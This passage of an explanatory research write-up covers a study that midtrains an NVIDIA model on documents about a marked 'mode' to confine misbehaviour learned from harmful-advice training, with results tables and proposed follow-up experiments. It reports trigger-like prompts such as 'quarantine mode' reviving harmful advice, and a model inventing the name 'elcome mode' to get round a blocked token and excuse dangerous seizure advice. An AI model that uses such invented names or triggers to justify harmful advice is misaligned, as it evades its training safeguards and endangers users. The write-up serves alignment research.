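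The main model was Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It went through three stages.

| Stage | Training text | Where the marker appears | What carries loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 300 million tokens of documents about the mode, 300 million of earlier pretraining text | Throughout the documents about the mode | Everything except the marker |
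| Assistant training | 200,000 ordinary conversations | Nowhere | The assistant's replies |
| Harmful-advice training | 18,447 conversations with dangerous advice on health, money and extreme sports | In the system prompt, in 64 different wordings | The assistant's replies |

The last stage simulates training data that teaches something useful and something bad at once. The researchers ran it five times, once each with the replies in their original form, in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and in verse. Ideally, the model would pick up the style but not the recklessness. They then tested the model with the plain system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

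The control model was not trained on the documents but had the same system prompts in the last stage, with the marker's name as ordinary text. The midtrained model gave harmful advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for the control. On six tests of broader misalignment, such as questions about its goals and requests for forbidden content, it averaged 0.17 and the control averaged 0.41. The control did no better than a model fine-tuned without a system prompt, so the prompts alone don't explain the improvement. The midtrained model also carried over the writing styles, and its advantage over inoculation prompting was largest for German and Shakespearean English.

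Part of the improvement depended little on what the documents said about unsafe behaviour. The researchers also wrote sets in which the mode makes an AI steer every conversation to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changes nothing. On average, these sets lowered the rate of harmful advice by 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by 13, compared with 32 and 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. So the subject of the documents mattered a lot for the kind of advice the model had trained on, but less for its behaviour elsewhere.

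### What the mask on the marker did

O'Brien and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but without masking the marker. Both models behaved well before the harmful-advice training. After it, the model trained with the mask was markedly less misaligned under the plain prompt, even though the marker is a small part of each document, which averages about 590 tokens. The two models carried over the writing styles about equally well, and the masked one kept slightly more of its general ability.

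The difference must come from midtraining, because the marker doesn't occur in the assistant training, and in the last stage it occurs only in the system prompt, which carries no loss in either version. So the result depends on whether the model learned to predict the marker while training on the documents. The researchers say they don't understand why.

Ordinary loss may make the mode less dependent on the marker. To predict the marker, a model has to infer from the preceding words that a document is about the mode, so it must represent the mode before the marker appears. The later training on harmful advice might then attach to that representation, which other text can also activate. With the mask, the model uses the marker only to predict other words, so the representation may depend more on the marker being present. Researchers could test this by using a linear probe to check for the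 mode in both models when they answer under a plain prompt.

The unmasked model might also sometimes write the marker in its own replies and then continue as if in the mode. Counting markers in its output would show whether this happens.

Results from other studies fit the first explanation, though none of them tests it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, the new token works well even though the model practises writing it, for instance when asked to name the behaviour in a transcript. But that practice changes only the token's own vectors and leaves every other weight fixed, so the rest of the model can't learn to represent the behaviour in advance. Slocum and colleagues' false documents also had a greater effect when the tag in front of them carried no loss.

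The comparison uses one midtrained model of each kind, so chance may account for some of the gap. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the masked midtraining on an equally large new sample of documents, harmful advice rose from 0.21 to 0.26 and broader misalignment from 0.17 to 0.19.

### A token the model knows but cannot write

The models learned a good deal about the marker without being trained to produce it. When O'Brien and colleagues asked several of the models for an English synonym after reinforcement learning, "quarantine" was among the most frequent answers. That is close to the marker's name, but the documents never used it as an ordinary word. The models must have inferred the meaning largely from the text around the marker, although the new token's initial values could have helped.

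During reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice, the software blocked the marker from the output, but midtrained models invented other names for the mode. One said it was in "elcome mode" before telling a user to hold down a person having a seizure. The researchers had to give such replies no reward, because the model was using the invented name to excuse the advice. Masking a single token, and even blocking the model from generating it, doesn't keep the model from expressing the idea in other words.

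### Where the method fell short

Prompts that merely resembled the training prompts brought back much of the bad behaviour. The researchers had hoped that a marker with no prior meaning would confine it better than an English instruction.

| System prompt for the midtrained model | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
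| The same, "in simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

None of these prompts contains the marker. With "quarantine", the model gave harmful advice about as often as the control did under the plain prompt. Before the harmful-advice training, it had given no harmful advice under any of the four prompts, so the words became triggers only in that last stage. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was not in the marked mode didn't reliably help either. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the presence of the marker mattered more than the meaning of the sentence containing it.

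Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, did at least as well. With 64 rewordings of an English instruction, it led to less harmful advice than any of the midtrained models, a similar amount of broader misalignment, and better transfer of the writing styles.

The marker worked best in reinforcement learning. When the reward was for dangerous advice alone, the main midtrained model stayed close to zero under the plain prompt in every run, while at least one run with inoculation prompting did not. But another model midtrained on the same amount of similar text did far worse, so the first model's result may have been luck. When the reward also covered following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better than the marker.

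The method worked less well on other sizes of the same model family. It had no consistent effect on the 30-billion-weight model. On the 550-billion-weight model, it reduced broader misalignment but not harmful advice, and documents about harmless topics worked about as well as those about unsafe behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the set-up only for the 120-billion-weight model, so better settings might exist for the others.

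Misalignment fell as the researchers increased the documents from 10 million to 300 million tokens, but at 1.8 billion tokens the rate of harmful advice had risen from 0.26 to 0.38. They suggest that models learn the bad behaviour in a document more readily than the statement that it belongs only to the mode. If so, this resembles what happened with disclaimers, and the ordinary loss on the AI's bad replies may be a cause.

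### Masking the descriptions of misaligned AI

The obvious next step would be to mask those replies, but none of the studies discussed here has done so. O'Brien and colleagues masked only the marker and kept the full loss on the AI's dangerous advice. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI likewise kept the full loss on the stories they used about badly behaved AI. Inoculation prompting also trains the model to write the bad replies. The nearest evidence comes from the programmers' quirks in the Surprise Masking experiments, but those were harmless coding habits, not descriptions of AI.

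O'Brien and colleagues' documents would suit such a test, because many have a researcher's comment after the AI's reply, and the model could still be trained on the comment while the reply is masked. The researchers also tried documents that describe the mode without a transcript, and these reduced misalignment less than documents with one. Masking the replies should remove the transcripts' advantage if they help by teaching the model to write bad replies after the marker, but not if they help by giving the comments something to explain. The documents without transcripts had only about half as many tokens and so were repeated more often in training, which may account for part of the difference.

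The test would need a setting where the unmasked documents do some harm. O'Brien and colleagues' model showed almost no misalignment under a plain prompt until it was trained on harmful advice, so a mask could hardly have improved it before then. Tice and colleagues' models would be a better starting point, since text about badly behaved AI seemed to raise their rate of misaligned choices on some questions. A researcher could train one model with loss on those full passages, one with the AI's actions masked and one with the passages removed. If the masked model made as many bad choices as the first, it would have learned them from what the text says about AI, without being trained to write the AI's actions.
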